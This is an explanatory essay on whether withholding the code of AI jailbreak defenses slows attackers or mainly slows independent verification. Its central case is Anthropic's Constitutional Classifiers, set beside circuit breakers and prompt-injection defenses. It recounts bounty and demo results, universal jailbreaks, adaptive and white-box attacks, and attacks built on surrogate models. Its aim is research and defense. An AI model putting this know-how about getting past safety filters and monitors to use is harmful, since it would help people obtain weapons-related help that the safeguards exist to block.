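# Does withholding the code of AI safety defenses slow attackers, or only replication?

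## What is withheld, and what would count as slowing someone down

In AI safety, a defense is a method for keeping people from misusing or manipulating an AI model. Companies and universities publish research papers about their defenses, some without the code, the trained model or the full settings. One reason they give is security, because someone with the code could take their time studying the defense and looking for a way past it. But other researchers would use the same code to check whether the defense works. Withholding it may slow attackers, or it may mostly slow this checking.

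Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a filter that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a whole field, such as chemical weapons. The filter consists of guard classifiers, separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The team explained how it generated the training examples and listed practical tips "to help reproduce our results". It did not publish the code, and it noted in a footnote that it had left out certain details "to preserve system security".

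So the paper invites people to rebuild the filter but also withholds something from them. How much that matters depends on what a tester wants to do. The most informative test of a filter is an adaptive one, in which the tester designs attacks against that specific defense instead of taking them from a standard list. A filter can do well on known attacks simply because its makers trained it on similar ones. Designing attacks for a specific defense requires some knowledge of it, and the code is only part of that knowledge.

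### What "code" covers

Authors can release or withhold at least eight things. The table lists them from the general idea to the running product, with Anthropic's filter as the example.

| Layer | What it is | What Sharma and colleagues gave |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Train separate models on examples generated from written rules, and let them screen prompts and answers | In the paper |
| Written method | Steps for making the data, the training objective, the grading of tests | In the paper, minus some details |
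| Prompts and policy text | The rules themselves (the "constitution") and the templates placed around each input | An example constitution for chemical weapons, and the templates |
| Training code | The programs that carry out the method | Not released |
| Training data | Generated examples, harmless examples from contractors, known attacks | A description |
| Weights | The numbers inside the trained classifiers | Not released |
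| Thresholds | The scores above which the filter blocks | The rule for choosing them |
| Live system | The filter as it runs, with everything around it | Use of a prototype, for invited testers |

A paper nearly always gives the idea and some written version of the method, but papers vary in what else they release. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined the papers that five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences accepted between 2021 and 2025. They distinguish papers with no code, papers with a trained model and the code to run it, and papers that also include the training code. Between 40 and 50 percent of papers shared code, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. A defense paper without code is therefore ordinary, and missing code alone is poor evidence that anyone withheld it for security reasons.

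The rules also allow authors to withhold code. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) reprints the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, gives authors. The checklist doesn't require them to release code, but they must provide some reasonable way to reproduce the work, such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, or a saved copy of the weights. These options let a reader do very different things. Instructions let a reader build something similar, while hosted access lets a reader query the original model without seeing its internals.

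In Anthropic's case, the training code alone would not have been enough to reproduce the filter. The classifiers are modified Claude models, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic generated the training examples with a model that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. An outsider with all the training code would still have to substitute other models for both, and would end up with a similar but not identical filter.

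Thresholds can change what a filter does, so anyone who rebuilds one with the wrong thresholds is testing a different filter. Anthropic's first prototype, set for caution, refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with new thresholds among other changes, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

The live system can also fail when the underlying method is sound. During Anthropic's tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a deployment error rather than a weakness in the classifiers, and training code would not have revealed it. Live systems also change. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor with a different architecture and new thresholds, so even a perfect copy of the 2025 filter would have been outdated.

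### What an attacker needs and what a researcher needs

An attacker needs only one success against the live system, and doesn't need to know why the attack worked or whether the paper's figures are accurate. For the gravest kinds of misuse, the success has to be a universal jailbreak, because a novice following a long technical process needs many correct answers and cannot tell good ones from bad. A universal jailbreak is much harder to find, but the attacker can still stop at the first one that works.

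An outside researcher, meaning someone who tests a defense in good faith and does not work for its makers, has to establish more than an attacker does. The researcher has to measure how often the defense fails, against what kinds of attack, and how many harmless questions it refuses, and then convince other people of the results. This takes either a faithful copy of the defense or permission to test the original, and permission can be hard to get. Attackers can ignore a tool's terms of service, but good-faith researchers are expected to follow them, and Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the terms of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws.

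Black-box access to a system means being able to send it inputs and see its outputs, but not its internals. White-box access means having the weights and code, so that one can inspect the internals and compute on them. Once a company puts a filter into a public product, every user, including attackers, has black-box access to it. Withholding the code and weights prevents white-box access but leaves black-box access in place. Some access falls between the two. Anthropic's invited testers, for example, had black-box access and a description of the architecture. Hall and colleagues find little agreement on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient for understanding an AI system.

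People without white-box access can build or borrow a stand-in model (papers call it a surrogate) to imitate the system they cannot inspect. A rough stand-in may be good enough for an attacker, who can soon test whether the attempt also works on the live system. It is a problem for a researcher, because if a rebuilt defense breaks, the original authors can reply that the rebuild was bad. They may be right, because *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained from the same data recipe can have different weaknesses.

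Researchers also distinguish two ways of checking a result. Reproduction means running the original code to see whether it gives the reported result. Hicsonmez and colleagues quote the definition used by the ACM, the main professional society in computing, which requires an independent team to obtain the results with the original code and data. Replication means rebuilding the method from its description and testing whether the claim holds. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes replication as labor-intensive and "highly understudied". Older papers may use the two words the other way round, because the ACM did so before swapping them to match the rest of science (*Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management*, 2023).

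Without the code, outsiders cannot reproduce the results. They can still replicate them with more work, but a replication tests whether the method works when someone else builds it. Only tests of Anthropic's own filter can show whether that filter works.

### Two delays

Attacker delay is how much later someone breaks a defense because its authors withheld the code. Verification delay is how much later the first credible independent test arrives, for the same reason. Let B be the time from publication to the first break and V the time from publication to the first credible independent test. Then:

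- attacker delay = B (code withheld) − B (code released)
- verification delay = V (code withheld) − V (code released)

For any one defense, we can observe only one term in each line. Suppose a laboratory publishes a filter without code in January and someone breaks it in April. B with the code withheld is then three months. If the break would have come in March with the code released, the attacker delay is one month, not three. If the attackers had no use for the code, the delay is zero. It could even be negative, if releasing the code would have brought in researchers who found the hole first and got it closed.

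People in computer security have argued about secrecy at least since 1883, when Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has its design. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) say they know of no rigorous empirical study of the reasoning behind that argument. They suggest this may be because realistic data are hard to get, and because researchers would have to work out what would have happened if an open system had been closed, or a closed one open.

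Comparing defenses published with code to defenses published without it is the obvious substitute, but its value is limited because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A filter on a commercial product attracts more people who want to get past it than a filter on a research model does, and its owner has more reason to keep repairing it. The dates of breaks are also unreliable. Researchers who break a defense publish the result, but people who break it to misuse the model have good reason to keep quiet, so the first recorded break may come well after the first actual one. Credible independent tests are easier to date, since a test has to be published to convince anyone, but people can disagree about whether a test of a partial rebuild is credible.

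The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Delaying attackers by a month is useful if the developer spends that time finding and fixing weaknesses, but much less useful if the filter stays as it is. If verification is delayed by a month, users and regulators have to rely on the developer's word in the meantime.

### Why authors keep code back

Code for a defense is dual-use. A researcher can use a copy of a guard classifier to measure its errors, and an attacker can use it to practice attacks. Hall and colleagues compare the debate over misuse of AI with earlier ones over encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, which criminals use and dissidents and journalists depend on. Security researchers overwhelmingly favored building and studying such tools, though Hall and colleagues add that the judgment depends on context.

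Material for testing defenses can likewise help both researchers and attackers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), on defenses for AI agents that use software tools, came with a public test harness and method. Its author held back the full set of attacks until the archival version, saying that others could repurpose them.

Security can therefore be a reason for withholding. Hall and colleagues, who argue for openness, accept that a well-built system may be harder to break if its design is hidden, because an attacker must first figure out how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection.

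Other reasons for withholding code have nothing to do with attackers. Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, asked 134 machine-learning researchers at American universities what weighed against sharing theirs. The most common answer, from 78 percent, was the time it takes to clean up and document the code. About half (52 percent) did not want to deal with users' questions. Forty percent cited patents and other intellectual property, 34 percent legal barriers such as copyright, and 32 percent the possibility of helping competitors. Misuse was not on Stodden's list of factors. The survey is old and covers academics, so the proportions at a company today may be quite different, but there is no reason to think the chores have gone away. Hicsonmez and colleagues still list lack of time to polish the code and the departure of the developer who wrote it among the common excuses,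 and they accept neither.

Hall and colleagues note that AI developers may also face serious legal and ethical trouble if they disclose training data containing private material. A guard classifier trained on real users' conversations would raise this problem. Anthropic's team took its harmless examples from contractors, not from production traffic.

These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they all result in a missing repository. Hicsonmez and colleagues put legal reasons, security and competition under a single heading. Park and Park go further and argue that vendors who want to protect intellectual property and other business interests have "every incentive" to argue for secrecy on security grounds. Any particular security claim may still be true, but it is easy to make, and authors with several reasons for withholding code can give the most respectable one.

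Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if a company's paper contains enough to rebuild the method, withholding the code gains only a little time over competitors, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. The same reasoning applies to attackers, since a capable attacker can rebuild the defense from the paper if a researcher can. But the argument oversimplifies the case of layered systems, where a paper could say enough for others to test the general method and still leave out the training data and thresholds of one deployed filter. Those details might help an attacker more than they help science.

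How authors handle withheld material is better evidence of their motive than the reason they state. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* withheld one layer for a limited time, which fits a worry about misuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends withholding exact attack prompts and automation code from the public while preserving them for authorized auditors. Authors worried only about misuse should find it fairly easy to accept a similar arrangement for a defense, whereas those protecting a product from competitors have more to lose by it, even under a confidentiality agreement.

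## Jailbreak defenses published without code, and what followed

Anthropic's filter has the best-documented history of any defense published without its code. The company twice invited outsiders to attack it and reported the results. Other groups have since built filters on the same idea, and Anthropic has published a successor.

### How the 2025 filter works

Sharma and colleagues described the method in January 2025. It starts with the constitution, a plain-language list of topics to block and topics to allow. In the chemical-weapons example, the classifiers should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model that does not refuse harmful requests writes prompts on each topic and answers them. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize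 a topic in many forms. Including examples from the allowed list made the classifiers over 40 percent more robust, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless requests can use a stricter threshold without refusing too many of them.

One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

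To train this second classifier, the team labels each complete answer y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is not. If p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, training minimizes:

- loss = λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first term is the ordinary training objective of a language model, and λ sets its weight. The estimate could be the classifier's current score, s_t, or its highest score so far. The highest score matches how the filter runs, because an answer that has been cut off cannot resume. But it can make training unstable, since only the top-scoring token then affects the update. The team therefore moves gradually from one to the other:

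- p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A competent team could implement this much from the paper, but it would not know which other details were omitted, because the footnote about system security does not list them.

The paper also covers two systems. Human testers attacked a prototype that screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The constitution printed in the paper belongs to a later system, which screened only for chemical weapons and refused far fewer harmless requests. That later system blocked over 95 percent of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. A reader who rebuilt the filter from the printed constitution would therefore not be copying the system that withstood the human testers.

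### The invited testers

Sharma and colleagues recruited their testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying people to find security flaws. The team invited 405 of the 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Over two months, the testers looked for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The top reward was $15,000.

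The team estimated the testers' effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours some testers reported. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six when an answer needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave. When the team required as much detail as that model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful tester obtained six across all their reports. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting weaknesses in the automated grading, so these numbers may overstate how much useful information the testers obtained.

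Sharma and colleagues used a simple probability model to show why partial success might not help an attacker much. The model assumes a process with many steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing a step is 95 percent with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent with a half-detailed one. An attacker as good as the best tester gets full detail 60 percent of the time and half detail otherwise, so the average chance per step is 77 percent. Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of finishing is tens of thousands of times lower than with an unguarded AI model. The researchers call their calculation illustrative because real steps are not independent and people recover from mistakes by asking again.

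The apparent universal jailbreak caused by a deployment error also occurred during this program. The output classifier correctly flagged the harmful content, but the system still sent up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words.

### The public demo

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a demo in which anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

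Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on days six and seven. According to Anthropic's account of the demo, one of the four had a universal jailbreak. A second had a borderline one, which needed parts of the answer fed in for the last question and substantial changes for some others. The other two got detailed answers to every question but did not use one general method for all of them. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

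The company put the effort at about 3,700 hours by 339 participants, but this counts only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. The smaller figure is the better measure of skilled effort, but the larger one is closer to how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak by opening a system to the public.

Anthropic named two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update them. A real attacker, however, would not have a seven-day deadline. The grader made few mistakes that mattered. It refused to grade about 1 percent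 of submissions, and Anthropic later found that 0.26 percent would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader.

In the demo, attackers found a universal jailbreak within a week without having the code. Even if publishing the code would have let them find one on the first day, withholding it could have delayed them by less than a week. Withholding code might delay attackers longer for a live product, where the company watches for suspicious users, because with the code they could practice unobserved on a private copy.

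The two tests are hard to compare. The invited testers spent more hours than the demo's 339 participants and found no universal jailbreak, but they faced a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. They also had to answer ten questions instead of eight and got slower feedback.

### Two rebuilds

The first open stand-in for Anthropic's system appeared in June 2025, about five months after the paper. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, built it with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They published the code and described the stand-in as "inspired by" Anthropic's system in *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025).

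The pipeline copies the general layout, with one classifier checking prompts and another checking answers, but not the training. Instead, the team gave Gemma 2, an open model from Google, a few worked examples and prompted it to classify text as harmful or not. The output classifier runs only on the complete answer, whereas Anthropic's checks it token by token. The guarded model is the open Qwen3-14B. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that every pipeline they compared refused 15 percent of a set of harmless queries. They acknowledge that this refusal rate is too high for most uses and favors the defender.

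This simple arrangement did surprisingly well against standard attacks, outperforming ShieldGemma, a guard classifier that Google had fine-tuned from the same base model. But FAR.AI's summary of the project, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, raises the possibility that such attacks fail only because nobody designed them for layered defenses. McKenzie and colleagues then broke the pipeline with an adaptive attack and also reported weaknesses in the live safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

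The stand-in result cannot confirm or refute Sharma and colleagues' claim, because the stand-in lacks the constitution-based training that was their paper's main idea. Even a much closer copy would settle little about the original. The Claude Opus 4 result, which came from testing the deployed product, is more direct evidence about Anthropic's safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues also dispute how much the original evidence shows. They argue that a time-limited exercise with human testers could "severely overestimate" a system's security, and the demo gives their argument some support.

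Their advice to developers is more favorable to secrecy. They recommend that developers tightly control access to safeguard components and closely related models, including any they might release as open weights, because an attack developed on a similar model may also work on the real one. The team published its own pipeline for others to study, which is consistent with this advice because no company relied on it to protect a product.

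A closer copy of the training method took much longer. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, appeared in July 2026, 17 months after the original. Its developers call it the first open-weight implementation of the constitutional approach. They released two classifiers built on Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

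HaloGuard takes three things from Anthropic's method: a written constitution that specifies what the training data should contain, synthetic examples made from it, and careful attention to harmless examples. It goes well beyond the published rules, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier could not simply learn to block alarming words. The dataset contains about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages.

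But HaloGuard checks only prompts. Sharma and colleagues had measured what each of their two classifiers contributed, using a sample of attacks from the invited testers. With only Claude's own safety training, about 14 percent of the attacks succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. On that sample, the input classifier, which is the part HaloGuard copies, stopped most of the attacks that got past Claude's training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

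HaloGuard's developers compared it with other open guard classifiers on seven sets of test prompts. Both versions of HaloGuard had higher average F1 scores than the other guards, with 90.9 out of 100 for the smaller version and 92.0 for the larger. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. The smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones, though the developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the test sets.

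These results support the idea that a written constitution can produce a good classifier, even a small one. They do not test the claim that drew attention to Anthropic's paper, that a filter could withstand thousands of hours of attack by people looking for a universal jailbreak.

The outsiders who tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in depth did so with the company's cooperation. Sharma and colleagues thank UK AISI and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, for attacking prototypes before publication. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK AISI researcher describes finding attacks on the classifiers, reporting them to Anthropic and working with the company on fixes. Such arrangements can produce an independent test before a paper appears, but readers learn the results only if someone publishes them.

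### The second version

Cunningham and colleagues published the successor in January 2026, again as a paper without code. They first ran more tests on the previous generation, in a version that by then guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses over 695,000 queries. Four were universal jailbreaks at the half-detail standard, so the result of the 2025 demo had not been a fluke. The testers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

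In response, the team replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses but cost 50 percent more to run. To bring the cost down, they put a cheap classifier in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. In the final version, that first check is a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it writes:

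- probability of harm = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the model's internal activations at token t, W and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the team gives the most weight to tokens where the probe's score is high. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

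The system refused 0.05 percent of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the computing required, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts.

| Version | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
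|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | None by program testers; some by outside experts |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for the final version is weaker than it looks. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payment scheme between tests.

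Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote. A clean result from one group of testers, even a large and well-paid one, may reflect the group's limits as much as the filter's strength. In February 2026, a month after the paper, UK AISI announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, using only black-box access.

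Outsiders would find the new system harder to copy than the old one, although the paper is in some ways more specific. It gives the weights for combining the two scores in the final decision, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier. But the probe uses Claude's internal activations, which only Anthropic can see. An outsider could train a similar probe on an open model and learn whether the technique works there, though that would reveal little about how well Claude's probe performs.

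Anthropic has kept changing its safeguards since then. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos. The models were back by July 1, and Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

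### Other closed defenses and their open counterparts

OpenAI has also published defenses as papers without the training code. Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and a user's above text from web pages or tools. Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught OpenAI's reasoning models the text of the company's safety policies and trained them to think through those policies before answering. OpenAI has described guard classifiers too. Cunningham and colleagues compare their design with an OpenAI system in which a fast first model passes conversations about biology on for closer inspection.

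Google has taken a similar approach to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind repeatedly attacked its Gemini models with automated methods and trained them on the results. The company did not release the defended model's weights.

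Most of these methods change the main model instead of adding a filter around it, which makes them even harder to check independently. If someone jailbreaks ChatGPT, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the instruction hierarchy, the policy training, or some other layer failed, so they cannot tell which published claim was wrong.

Some of this work has open counterparts. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues (2025) released the weights and training recipe for models that resist prompt injection, arguing that research on attacks and defenses needs open models. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the user supplies. Outsiders can test these models as thoroughly as they like, but the results apply only by analogy to the safeguards inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

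### Circuit breakers and Cygnet

The closest thing to a matched pair comes from a single paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, in which Zou and colleagues (2024) trained models to disrupt their own harmful answers. Training pushes the model's internal activations away from their original values on harmful examples and keeps them close to those values on harmless ones. When the model begins a harmful answer, it tends to become incoherent and produce nothing useful. McKenzie and colleagues note that no major developer is publicly known to have adopted such methods, possibly because they can increase refusals and are complicated to implement.

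In June 2024, the group released the code for circuit breakers and two trained models. The same paper reported results for Cygnet, a stronger model that combined circuit breakers with further measures. Also that month, Gray Swan, the company behind Cygnet, offered access to it through its own service but kept the weights private.

Researchers broke the open models after about a month. In July 2024, Thompson and Sklar, and separately Schwinn and Geisler, reported breaking them with white-box access. In August, Li and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human testers had got past both the open circuit-breaker model and Cygnet.

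The comparison is only weak evidence that attackers were delayed by about a month. Cygnet had extra protections, so it might have lasted longer even if Gray Swan had published everything. Attackers could also study its open relative, so Cygnet was never as secret as a defense with no published code would be. The July attacks required weights, so keeping Cygnet's weights private prevented anyone from running those attacks on it directly, but didn't stop people from attacking it through conversation.

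### The cases side by side

The dates below are for the first publicly recorded break or rebuild. "Unknown" means that no date is established, not that the defense has held.

| Defense | Published | What was released | First public break | First independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | Paper | Unknown | Unknown |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | Paper, code, weights | July 2024 | Unknown |
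| Cygnet | June 2024 | Test results, hosted access | August 2024 at the latest | Unknown |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | Paper | Unknown | Unknown |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | Paper, example rules, prompt templates, one-week demo | February 2025, in the demo | June 2025 (layout only); July 2026 (input side only) |
| Gemini's prompt-injection defenses | May 2025 | Paper | Unknown | Unknown |
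| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | Paper, code, weights | October 2025 at the latest | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Weights, technical report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | Paper | Possibly February 2026 | Unknown |

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had overcome twelve published defenses, including Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers.

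The difference between the averages of the open and closed rows can't be attributed to code, because the rows differ in other ways. A "break" of Constitutional Classifiers meant one general method that got detailed answers to eight questions, while a break of circuit breakers meant a high success rate on a standard set of harmful requests. Anthropic also offered prize money and a grader, which probably brought its break forward. The last column is hard to compare too. Nobody needs to rebuild circuit breakers from the description when the code is available, so we can't infer from an empty cell there whether people have checked the method.

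For the closed defenses, withholding the code cannot have delayed the first break by longer than the defense lasted. In the table, that was under a week for Constitutional Classifiers, in the conditions of the demo, and under three months for Cygnet. It is unknown how much of either period, if any, was due to the missing code.

Verifying the defense has taken longer. Five months after Anthropic's paper, outsiders had a substitute with the same layout but different training. After 17 months, they had reproduced the training method for one of the two classifiers. Neither rebuild had been through a human test like the one Sharma and colleagues reported. Some of this delay would have occurred even if the code had been published, because the original also depends on Claude's private weights and thousands of hours of paid testing.

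## What the code tells a reader that the paper does not

A paper describes a method in a few pages, but the code has to specify every step. Anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper must fill in whatever its authors left out because they lacked space, thought it obvious or wanted to keep it private.

A team rebuilding a guard classifier from a paper's general description has to start with the data mixture. The paper may list the kinds of data used, such as generated harmful prompts, translations and harmless conversations, without giving the proportions. The team must also choose the prompt formatting, meaning the instructions and markers placed around each text before the model reads it. A classifier trained with one format may give different scores with another. The paper may also leave out default settings, such as the maximum text length, which the original programmers may never have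 thought about because their software filled them in. If the software shortens texts that exceed the maximum, it matters whether it cuts the beginning or the end.

The order of the steps can change the result even if each step is done correctly. If the team paraphrases its examples and then splits them at random into a training set and a test set, versions of the same example will end up in both, and the classifier will look more accurate than it is. Splitting first avoids the problem. A paper that mentions both steps in one sentence may not make clear which came first.

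The threshold for blocking is a single number, but the team can't work it out from a description of the training. If the paper reports what fraction of harmless requests the filter refused, and on what data, the team can at least adjust its own threshold until its filter refuses the same fraction.

Finally, there are retry rules. When a classifier times out, the program might ask again, block the request or let it through. Retries also affect how a test measures a defense. If each attempt at a request gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

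- 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, five attempts give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. Two teams could therefore publish very different figures for the same defense.

Six decisions with three reasonable options each allow 3^6 = 729 versions of the filter. Many would probably behave alike, but the team does not know in advance which decisions matter, and testing each one may take a new training run.

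Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of unwritten knowledge by how they can be recovered. Authors leave out relational knowledge because they expect readers to know earlier work, and someone rebuilding the method can usually find it in the code of related papers. Somatic knowledge is skill gained from experience, such as recognizing from a training log that something is wrong, and people rebuilding a method acquire it by running their own code and fixing what fails. Collective knowledge consists of a field's habits, such as its usual ways of preparing data, which can be seen only by comparing many implementations. Li, Wang and colleagues built an AI system that looks for all three. The code it wrote for 40 recent papers had an average performance gap of about 10 percent compared with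 the official code.

Their definition covers only decisions that a rebuilder could settle with enough related code and test runs. It may not cover a detail that authors withheld on purpose, such as the threshold of one company's filter, because a rebuilder won't find that in earlier papers.

Code also shows what the authors ran, which may differ from what they wrote. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. These discrepancies don't necessarily affect the articles' conclusions, but a reader with only the text could seldom have found them.

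### Rebuilding by hand

Much of the evidence on rebuilding methods by hand comes from one person, Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff replicated 162 of them, or 63.5 percent, generally counting an attempt as successful if it confirmed at least 75 percent of the paper's claims.

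Of the papers' own features, readability had the strongest link to successful replication. Raff replicated every paper that took only one reading to implement. Papers that gave their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, were also replicated more often. Papers whose authors had released code were not replicated significantly more often than the rest. Raff never used that code, so this result suggests that authors who release code do not write noticeably more complete papers, not that code is useless.

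Raff also emailed authors with questions about 50 papers, and replicated 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The authors evidently knew a good deal that they had not written down, though some of the difference may arise because a reply also encourages someone to keep trying. An author who omitted details for security reasons is unlikely to supply them by email.

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but recalled unclear notation, missing steps, and minor unreported settings that made a large difference. Raff never replicated a paper that required a computing cluster, despite having access to one.

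In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) worked out how long 90 of the successful attempts had taken. The median was 53.5 days, and the mean was 218.8 because some attempts took years. These are calendar days, and Raff did not work continuously, so the attempts took less work than the figures suggest. The times also reflect one person's skills and interests. Many of the methods were well-known algorithms with lecture notes that Raff could consult, which a new defense would not have.

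The 2019 study mentions one effort, then under way, to rebuild OpenAI's GPT-2, which is a language model rather than a defense. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. The general design was public, so outsiders mainly needed similar training data and enough computing power. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version that August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

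### Rebuilding with AI agents

AI agents, which write and run programs on their own, have made rebuilding code from a paper far faster, but they are less good at matching the original's results.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (April 2025) had agents write all the code for 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. They graded the work on 8,316 criteria. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and the rest whether its results match the paper. An agent's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhDs scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent.

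The agents had more information than an ordinary reader. Because the papers were unclear in places, Starace and colleagues gave the agents a list of clarifications from each paper's authors. A team rebuilding a defense whose makers won't answer questions would not have these clarifications.

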